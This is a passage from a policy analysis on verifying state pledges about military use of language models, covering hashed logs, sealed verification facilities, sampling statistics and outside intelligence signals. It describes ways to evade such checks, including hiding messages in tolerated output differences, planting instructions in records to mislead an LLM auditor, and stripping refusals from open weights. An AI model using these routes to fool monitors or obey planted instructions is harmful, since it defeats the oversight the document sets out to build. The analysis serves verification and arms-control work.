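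Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every copy. Their proposal, the strictest, is security strong enough to stop weights from leaving a data centre, along with close monitoring of the data centre itself. This could work for a future model that nobody has published or stolen, but it can't recover the copies of DeepSeek and Qwen that the PLA already has. They also suggest designing models to refuse to violate international agreements. A state with its own copy could remove that refusal like any other, so this proposal also depends on keeping the weights secure.

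Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to impose such restrictions soon. The US government considered banning open weights this summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The November rule from BIS also abolished an export classification for model weights, which the government had never enforced and which had exempted published weights anyway.

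China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, but the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The final list could be stricter, but the draft would not reduce the availability of any Chinese model that the planning staff could download today.

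### The case for openness

Restrictions would also hurt many people with no connection to armed forces. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease from the leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Neither project could easily depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices or withdraw its service.

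Governments have a similar interest in privacy. Open weights let a state with no large AI provider of its own translate a cabinet paper without exposing it to the United States or China. The same privacy would also hide a breach by the state's planning staff, and no release policy can preserve it for one use and remove it for the other.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals in the short run. But keeping the best models closed would make defenders depend on a few companies'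 decisions about whom to serve.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model on their own machines without the developer's permission, which gives a verifier a kind of evidence that hosted models don't. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both did this with GLM-5.2. CAISI found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. If a state declared that its planning staff used GLM-5.2, a rival could work out fairly precisely what that model can do. But if the staff had trained the model further, the rival could not test the new version, because the only copy would be on the staff's own servers.

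## Could tamper-evident logs inside a closed network replace the provider's view?

When the 200 planning officers run a model on their own servers, those servers can still record every request. The state could use the records to show a rival that it is keeping its pledge not to select targets with language models. But the rival has little reason to believe a log that the state wrote itself, and the state won't hand over a log that contains its plans.

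A few researchers are trying to solve both problems with cryptography and a sealed room. The fullest design is in Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft published so that readers could find its mistakes. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The draft assumes a worst case in which the inspected state colludes with all its companies to cheat and the verifier wants to steal the state's secrets.

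### From a prompt to a yes or no

Suppose an officer asks the model to translate a railway timetable. The server saves the prompt, the answer, the time and the model's settings. It then computes a hash of the record, a fixed-length string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can compute the text from the hash. A rival might still guess a short prompt, hash the guess and look for a match, so the server should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

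The server can also link the records, so that each hash depends on the one before:

**new hash = H(previous hash, new record)**

Here H is the hash function. If somebody later removed record 500, every hash from that point on would change.

The state sends the hashes to the verifier and keeps the text. This is a cryptographic commitment, because a record altered afterwards would no longer match its hash. At 4,000 requests a day, the hashes would take up only about 128 kilobytes. Their number and timing might reveal a burst of work on the night before an attack, so the state would probably send a fixed number every hour, adding blanks when needed.

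The verifier chooses records at random, and must do so after the state has committed. A state that knew beforehand which records the verifier would open could falsify only those.

The state then takes the text of the chosen records into a sealed facility on its own premises. In Cankaya's system overview, the facility contains at least three small computer clusters, connected to the outside only through a few controlled links. The state trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each cluster checks the text against the hash, re-runs the request to see whether the model gives the recorded answer, and judges whether the request broke the agreement. If the clusters agree, the facility releases a verdict, which can be as short as a yes or no. The state sees a copy of everything that leaves the facility.

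If the state can't produce text that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the clusters' results differ, the facility releases nothing and the parties investigate. The verifier could rig its cluster to cause mismatches, each of which would leak one bit of secret information, so the parties would have to agree on a limit for mismatches.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. A state could therefore easily keep several years of prompts, whereas commercial providers usually delete API prompts within a month or two.

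### How many records to open

Suppose that 0.1% of the records are violations. The chance that one random record is innocent is 0.999, so the chance that 3,000 are all innocent is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one violation. More generally, if a share p of the records are violations, n random records include at least one with probability:

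**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The number of random checks needed to detect a given rate of misreporting doesn't depend on the size of the log, which is convenient for a data centre that handles billions of requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) includes a similar calculation, in which 3,200 random checks detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

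The planning staff's violations could be much rarer than that. In the earlier example, the officers sent a million requests a year, and only 100 were for targets.

| Prohibited requests in a million | Chance that 3,000 random records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 26% | About 29,500 |
| 10 | 3% | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

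The verifier could improve its chances by sampling whole working days. The 200 officers work 50,000 officer-days a year. If the 100 prohibited requests fell on 50 of those officer-days, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The facility would have to open 60,000 records, but the verifier would also see what each officer asked before and after a request, which often reveals more than a single prompt.

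The verifier could even check the whole log. At 2,000 tokens per request, the staff use 8 million tokens a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a busy AI chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, so one chip could re-run the day's requests in a little over an hour. Sampling saves a lot of money at a large data centre, but the verifier could probably do without it here.

### Whether the log is true

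A hash shows only that nobody has changed a record since the state committed to it. If an officer asked for a ranking of air bases and the server logged a question about a railway timetable, the false record would still match its hash.

Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, are supposed to keep the state's software from choosing what to record. At least one stock exchange already uses them to keep evidence of trading. Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring every link between the model's servers and the outside world with taps that hash the traffic themselves. To cover the planning staff's prompts, the taps would have to sit between the servers and the officers' own computers. If those computers were inside the monitored area, the prompts would never cross a tap.

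The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as fused strands of glass fibre, gives the state a copy of everything the processor sends. The state recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. Its equipment then resends the hashes at controlled times, because slight delays could carry a hidden message. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the state hasn't altered them.

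As of June 2026, the design had not been tested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second. That is far too slow for a data centre, but it would easily carry the text traffic of 200 officers.

Re-running a request tests whether the declared model produced the logged answer. If the staff had secretly used a different model, the new answer would usually differ from the logged one. But the two can also differ when the staff did use the declared model, because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

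Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference programs gave identical results every time on Nvidia chips if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same, except with certain routines for compressed models. Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the log needs one extra integer for each step. Cankaya also reproduced a complete pass through a small model, Qwen 3 4B, bit for bit on ordinary processors. A verifier that distrusted the state's chips could therefore check their output on ordinary processors instead.

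Such emulation is slow, and an expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips multiplies the cost by around 10,000. Unexplained differences also remain. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tests cryptographic proofs of a model's output, four of 20 repeated runs on the same input gave different text. Engineers would have to find the cause of such differences before a mismatch could count as evidence of cheating.

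If checkers tolerated small differences, a state could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token of output. A data centre with 200,000 chips could use it to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A target list of twelve air bases chosen from a thousand takes only about 120 bits, which would fit into 1,200 tokens, or two or three ordinary answers. Unless checkers insisted on an exact match, staff could secretly run a prohibited request on a monitored server and hide the result in a translation.

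### Chips that sign their own records

An AI chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. In chip-based attestation, that software could record which model processed which input and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. It could also number the records with a counter that nobody can reset, so that a deleted record would leave a gap. Unlike a tap, which captures only what passes along a cable, attestation could cover what happens inside the chip.

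Baker and colleagues treat attestation as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Two others are taps and physical sensors, such as power meters. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

Attestation could eventually be the most precise of these, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

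The planning staff would need only a few new chips, so it could afford to replace its old ones. Finding a chip that both governments trust would be harder. PLA units have asked for Nvidia chips, but Beijing would hardly let an American chip keep signed records of their planning, and Washington would be just as reluctant to accept a Huawei chip's records as proof that a Chinese staff had kept its pledge.

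Cryptographic proofs might remove the need for trusted hardware. They let a state prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, and a zero-knowledge proof does so without revealing private data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours to produce one answer and its proof, and 46 seconds to check the proof without the model's weights. At that speed, 3,000 records would take one machine nearly five years. Computing the answer in a form suitable for the proof took most of the 13.9 hours, so faster software might help a lot. But even an instant proof would show only which model produced the answer, while the pledge concerns the officer's purpose in asking.

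Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues consider their data centre scheme possible within a few years, but it would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Nobody has yet assembled the system in Cankaya's overview, which aims for equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers could install within weeks or months.

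### A second machine

Even if all of this worked, an officer could ask the prohibited question on an unlogged machine, and the declared server's log would still be authentic and complete.

Baker and colleagues designed their layers for thousands of chips, partly because monitoring smaller uses would intrude more on ordinary computing. A large model needs several chips just to hold its weights, but those chips would fit in one cabinet. A reader objected that Cankaya's system overview fails if a state can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the problem important but outside the draft's scope.

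Baker and colleagues suggest that taps and attestation might extend to small deployments if a model's weights stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could decrypt them. That might work for a new closed model, but not for the DeepSeek and Qwen models whose weights are already public.

Power sensors would help even less, since a small deployment could fall within their margin of error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including periods when the chip was secretly training a model while supposedly serving one. Translating a timetable and ranking air bases both count as serving, so current measurements would do little to distinguish them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies methods for verifying hardware agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, either of which can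 run a small model.

The planning staff's small scale therefore makes its log easy to check but also easy to evade. A data centre with 100,000 chips is harder to check, because taps there have to handle enormous traffic, but its owner can't easily evade them by moving the work to another room.

### Who judges the prompts?

The facility also has to decide whether a logged request broke the pledge. Software can check a hash or an exact re-run, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a ranking of twelve bridges was for an evacuation or a strike. In Cankaya's system overview, language models called inspector agents would read the records and make such judgements.

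*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype of a similar auditor for private software. The auditor reads the files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is very little information about a large body of software, but it would be enough to identify eight air bases from a list of a thousand. The parties would therefore have to restrict which questions the verifier could ask, as well as how many.

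Rowstron tested the auditor on 21 pieces of research software, asking whether each did what its accompanying paper described. When the verifier had the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no every time. But 18 of the 63 answers to three vaguer questions, such as whether the software was complete and tested, also changed, even though the software was the same. Rowstron thinks these cases were borderline. Military prompts would probably include many such cases. The prototype also only simulated its secure hardware, and it sent material to Google's Gemini for analysis, which a planning staff couldn't allow.

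A state could try to manipulate the auditor by planting instructions in its own records, such as an order to ignore violations. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't entirely avoid reading these, but the system makes both sides sign a chain of hashes covering everything the auditor read. The attempt would therefore leave permanent evidence, though someone would still have to suspect manipulation and look for it.

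The judge's ordinary errors are probably a bigger problem, because they make the sampling calculation unreliable. If the judge wrongly flags one innocent record in a thousand, an audit of 3,000 records from a fully compliant staff would produce at least one flag about 95% of the time. That is the same chance an error-free judge would have of catching a staff with 0.1% violations. If the verifier waited for six flags before accusing anyone, it would still accuse the compliant staff in about 8% of audits. It would also miss the staff with 0.1% violations in about 45% of audits, even if the judge recognised every violation.

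A clean audit of 3,000 records would pass without a flag 95% of the time only if the judge made no more than about one false alarm per 58,000 records. Larger samples would help if the parties knew the error rate precisely. Otherwise, a state could hide violations among the expected false alarms. A commenter on Cankaya's system overview warned that the verifier might learn to dismiss the flags.

The parties also have to agree on which model judges the prompts. Beijing would worry that an American model had been trained to favour the United States, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese one. If all three clusters ran the same model, they would share its biases. If they ran different models, they would often disagree about borderline prompts, and each disagreement would start an investigation. The parties could test one model together beforehand, but the inspected state could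 then practise on its own copy until its prompts passed. Cankaya's system overview partly addresses this by proposing to check old records again with newer software, which a cheating state couldn't have practised on when it wrote the prompts.

A provider's investigators can also follow up on leads they weren't looking for. OpenAI exposed the campaign against Takaichi partly by comparing the user's reports with posts on the open internet. A sealed judge can't search the internet with secret text and is limited to the questions the parties agreed on.

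### Would any military agree?

A general staff could reject the scheme because it puts a rival's equipment in the same room as its war plans. One mistake could lose it a war, and all it would gain is the rival's confidence that it was keeping a single promise. Even if it had promised not to use models for targeting, logs of permitted work, such as translations and supply schedules, could reveal where an attack was coming. *How to Catch a GPU* sets these sovereignty concerns aside and considers only technical feasibility.

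States have nevertheless let rivals check some very sensitive sites by limiting what inspectors could see, which arms controllers call managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and open only some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. Under the START treaty of 1991, American and Soviet inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. IAEA inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the facility owner's supervision, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres.

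Nuclear researchers have also built systems much like the sealed facility. One of them, CIVET, measures radiation from a warhead, analyses it on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. These precedents make a sealed check more plausible. But CIVET only has to recognise a radiation pattern, which is far simpler than interpreting a planning officer's prompt. Even after three decades of such work, according to a review quoted in Cankaya's system overview, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

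START limited the number of warheads, so inspectors could count them even when covers hid their design. The planning staff's pledge restricts what it uses the model for, and the evidence of that is in the secret text. Managed access would better suit a different pledge, such as one to run only a declared model on a declared server. The facility could check that by re-running randomly chosen requests, and nobody would have to judge what the officers were asking.

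A state could also start by lodging hashes of its logs without promising to open any of them. If a rival later accused it of using a model to choose the targets of a particular strike, the state could open that day's log to a third party, and the hashes would show that nobody had rewritten it after the accusation. If the state refused, the rival wouldn't know whether it was hiding incriminating evidence or protecting other secrets.

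## Which outside signals remain when there are no logs to inspect?

A state may refuse to keep logs for a rival, or keep accurate logs on one machine while its planning staff uses another. The rival then has to rely on evidence gathered from outside, including by national technical means such as satellites and intercepts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe five ways to gather such evidence about AI: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

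These methods were chosen to detect unauthorised data centres and large training runs. Whether the physical methods could also detect a model serving a planning staff of 200 officers depends on how much hardware it needs.

### Hardware for 200 officers

Suppose each officer sends 100 requests a day, and each request uses 3,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer:

**200 officers × 100 requests × 3,000 tokens = 60 million tokens a day**

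This is over seven times the use assumed in earlier examples, which makes the staff easier to detect. It averages about 700 tokens a second over 24 hours, or about 2,100 a second if the officers do all their work in eight hours.

Openzeka's *Kimi K3 DGX B300 Inference Benchmark* (2026) measured Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. With 64 requests running at once, the server generated about 1,800 tokens a second. Openzeka distributes Nvidia hardware, and its test used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Lambda, which rents out chips, ran the same model on two connected servers with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and got a slower result. Nvidia has published measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an older type of server.

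SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) reports the highest figure, over 6,000 tokens a second from each chip. But that test replays coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens (SemiAnalysis, *InferenceX Articles*, 2026). Most of each input repeats text the server has already processed, so the server can reuse its earlier work. Officers asking separate questions would benefit much less from this reuse. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* gives a figure for an earlier Kimi model answering single questions, which is closer to the staff's work.

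| Model and hardware | Type of work | Tokens a second | Servers for 2,100 tokens a second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, one B300 server | Very short prompts and answers | About 1,800, counting answers only | 2 | Openzeka |
| Kimi K3, two B200 servers joined together | Long prompts | About 1,490 | 4 | Lambda |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one H200 server | 1,000-token prompts and answers | About 1,660 | 2 | NVIDIA |
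| Kimi K2.6, eight B300 chips | Single questions with long prompts | About 28,000 | 1 | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K3, eight B300 chips | Long coding sessions | About 48,700 | 1 | SemiAnalysis |

Two B300 servers are therefore a reasonable estimate. NVIDIA lists each at 14.5 kilowatts and 168 kilograms. The pair would fit in one cabinet and draw 29 kilowatts, about as much as two dozen American homes use on average, and cooling might add another 50%. Renting their sixteen chips would cost roughly $320,000 to $420,000 a year at the prices SemiAnalysis lists, which a defence ministry could easily hide in its budget.

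The staff might not even need a server. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored within one point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters, on a general index of ability. The Qwen model would take up about 14 gigabytes if compressed to four bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

### Satellites, power and chip sales

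Satellites can reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A data centre that large needs large cooling equipment, often including rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. A 100-chip system fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

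The smallest site that satellites reliably detect draws 10 megawatts, about 345 times as much as the planning staff's two servers. A site that size could serve 69,000 officers at the same rate, so even a large army could run models for all its planners without building anything that big.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is harder than recognising one in a photograph. The research group Epoch AI identifies sites by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, according to its *Methodology*. But it has said that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America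 for Hidden Datacenters* reports.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Millions of ordinary businesses use around 100 kilowatts, and a military base can generate its own power. The planning staff could use a diesel generator, and Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors like those on aircraft carriers could secretly supply a very large data centre.

Chip sales reveal more about ownership. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. The staff needs sixteen chips, the same number a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden surges in a region's chip imports, but sixteen chips are too few to cause one.

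Chips could also report their location. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* explains that a chip can exchange signals with several distant servers, and that the delays show roughly where it is. A chip on an air-gapped network can't exchange those signals. If a treaty required every chip to report, a missing report might be suspicious, but the owner could say that the chip was broken or in storage.

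These methods are better suited to detecting a central service for an entire armed force. If two million people used models as heavily as the planning staff, their servers would draw about 290 megawatts, and satellites could probably find them if they were all in one place. Satellite images still wouldn't show whether the force was using the servers to rank air bases or translate manuals.

### Contracts and tenders

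Unlike satellite images, procurement records can identify the model. Pentagon documents that The Intercept obtained through its 2026 lawsuit confirm that the department made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The stated aims are as broad as improving "military advantage". Later versions added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A verifier could therefore establish that the Pentagon had bought access to these companies' models, but learn very little about what officers asked them to do.

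The advertised value of a contract is also a poor guide to the scale of use. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's $200 million deal. OpenAI had received more from a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. Apart from a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company, nobody seems to have discussed that contract publicly.

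Many military AI awards, including the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, are harder to find because the Pentagon makes them through Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson notes that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. Another government database used to cover such awards, but in February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. US agencies also keep classified contracts out of the public databases.

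The public records may also contain false entries. A security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two invented $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into the government's data to demonstrate a weakness. He reported them to the authorities, but they were still there when Poulson wrote about them. A verifier would therefore want a second source before treating an unusual entry as evidence against a state.

Some Chinese tenders are more specific than anything legible in the Pentagon documents. The August 2025 PLA notice described earlier named DeepSeek and the unit's intended tasks, though the supplier may have delivered something else.

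Procurement records are most useful when a state pays a company to supply or adapt a model. They may contain no trace of a model if a planning staff downloads free weights and installs them on a server it already has.

### Model deliveries and updates

A supplier's records of its deliveries to a closed network are another clue. Regular updates suggest that the state still uses the model, although it may accept updates without using them if they are included in the price. If deliveries stop, the state can keep running the copy it has.

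Outsiders would struggle to notice the delivery of a model. Kimi K3's published files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to Lambda, so the whole model could fit on a pocket-sized drive. A verifier would need the supplier's records, an intercepted message or a public dispute to learn of the delivery. The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, revealed when the military had begun using Claude Gov.

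A treaty could require suppliers to declare the models they deliver to armed forces. The UN Register of Conventional Arms works a little like this, because exporters and importers both report transfers and others can compare the two accounts. A similar register for models would help with Gemini or Claude, but it would miss copies of DeepSeek that armed forces download themselves.

### Officers, contractors and leaks

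People are the best outside source on what a model is used for. An officer who has watched colleagues use a model to rank targets can describe the task, name the model and say how often they used it. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, to verify AI agreements within a year.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If all 200 officers know, there is a 63% chance that at least one reports it that year. If the state confines the work to five trusted people, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as one way to evade whistleblowers, and language models make this easier because they can do work that once needed a larger staff.

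Governments could also offer money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. But an officer who gives war plans to a rival risks prison or execution, and would probably need a safe place to live more than a reward.

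The state might also physically or digitally block its staff from contacting a verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. These would at least give every officer a chance to speak, provided the state didn't choose who attended or put a security official in the room.

A supplier's employees may know a lot even when the company has no logs. The Pentagon contracts let AI companies receive briefings on military missions and threats. Their employees, including any OpenAI engineers at combatant commands, could therefore learn what officers want from a model, but they couldn't lawfully share this with a foreign inspector.

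Leaks to journalists have revealed more than the contracts have about what states use the models for. The Washington Post report described earlier is one example. The Intercept cites another, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran.

A source can also be wrong or lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States publicly relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A verifier would need details it could check, such as the model's version, the server's location and the date of a request.

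### Tracing text and code to a model

If a planning document leaks, the verifier might be able to tell that a model wrote it. One method is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the software adds while choosing words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the software secretly labels half of the possible next tokens "green" at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. A person would use green tokens about half the time. If 130 of a document's 200 tokens are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 50,000. If 33 of 50 tokens are green, almost the same proportion, the probability is about one in 60.

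Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, and harder still in a target list. This kind of watermark needs the model to have a choice between several suitable words, and the model has no such choice when it gives the coordinates of an air base. Detecting the watermark also requires the secret key, so the verifier would need help from whoever holds it.

A state that runs a model on its own server can switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. Researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights instead. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that they did not reliably survive common changes such as further training or compression. A planning staff might remove such a watermark by accident while adapting the model to military vocabulary.

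Fingerprinting identifies a model by the habits it already has, so it doesn't need a watermark. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97% of the time, and many of the differences between the chatbots remained after another model had rewritten or translated the text. A verifier would have a harder task, since staff could choose from thousands of models and adapted versions, many of them closely related.

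A verifier can identify a model more reliably if it can send the model its own questions. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in 2025, distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. This could help an inspector confirm that a declared server runs the declared model, but it can't test a hidden server that the inspector can't reach.

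Most planning documents never leave the closed network, so these methods can't be used on them. They are more useful for propaganda and malware, which states send to other people. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent written instructions to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted online, asking for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the malware to a Russian military intelligence group with moderate confidence. The malware's code showed which model it used and for what purpose, without any records from the model's developer.

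### Captured equipment

Opponents can recover weapons that run a model on board. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and identified an Nvidia computing module inside it. The module shows that the drone could run AI software. To find out what the software did, investigators would have to extract it from the drone's memory, which may be encrypted or damaged.

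Investigators who captured a planning server could compare its weights with published files, and an exact match would identify the model. They might also recognise an adapted model, because further training often changes the weights only slightly. But such comparisons can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that the weights of one of Huawei's Pangu models were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied copying Qwen.

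The prompts on the server's disks could settle the question of purpose if the officers hadn't deleted them. Spies have sometimes obtained records of this kind in peacetime. In 2018 Israeli agents took about half a tonne of documents and discs from a warehouse in Tehran, including records of nuclear weapons work that Iran had denied. But a government that seized a server would have to convince others that it hadn't added anything to the disks. A rival would usually get such a machine only during a war, when it would be too late for the pledge to prevent much.

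### Strikes and exercises

Outsiders can also watch what an armed force does, but they see its strikes and not the planning, most of which happens beforehand. If a force that once took a week to prepare 20 targets now strikes 500 in two days, a model might have helped, or the planning staff might have spent five years preparing the list by hand.

Even clear evidence of automation wouldn't show that a language model was involved. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, said in 2023 that a system called the Gospel produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that. Those figures don't show what kind of software it was. The public knows about the system mainly because Israeli officials and insiders have talked about it.

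Mistakes are just as hard to interpret. Claude was supporting the US targeting platform at the time of the strike on the Iranian school mentioned earlier, but that alone doesn't show that the model was to blame. Poulson cites CNN's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the school as a military target was at least partly responsible, and officers could have made the same mistake with a paper file.

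Exercises might provide earlier evidence, since a staff that relies on a model has to practise with it. A rival might intercept complaints when the model stops working or notice that planning slows down. Baker and colleagues warn that without such evidence, the effects of a prohibited use might not show until it has caused harm.

### Combining the evidence

A verifier would look for signals that support each other. Together, a tender for a DeepSeek targeting tool, a shipment of sixteen chips to the same unit and an officer's description of the tool in use would make a fairly strong case, even though the state could explain away the first two.

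A state can weaken several signals with one decision. If five trusted officers use a downloaded model on an existing server, there is no contract, no new chip purchase, no unusual power use and almost nobody to leak. The verifier therefore can't count the absence of each signal as independent evidence that the state is complying.

The ratings below are rough judgements of what each signal could tell a verifier about a closed military deployment.

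| Signal | Existence | Scale | Identity of the model | Purpose of use | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Weak | Fair for thousands of chips | None | None | Large data centres |
| Power use and satellite images | Fair above 10 megawatts; almost none below | Good for a known large site | None | None | Large data centres |
| Contracts and tenders | Fair, if published | Weak | Good, if the record names it | Weak | Models a company supplies or adapts |
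| Deliveries and updates | Good, with the supplier's records | Weak | Good | None | Company models on closed networks |
| Insiders and vendor staff | Good | Fair | Good | Good, if other evidence supports it | Any deployment that enough people know about |
| Traceable text or code | Fair, if it leaves the network | None | Fair | Fair, if the content shows it | Propaganda and malware |
| Captured equipment | Good | Weak | Good, if the weights survive | Good, if the prompts survive | Weapons and seized servers |
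| Military behaviour | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | Sudden changes in the pace of operations |
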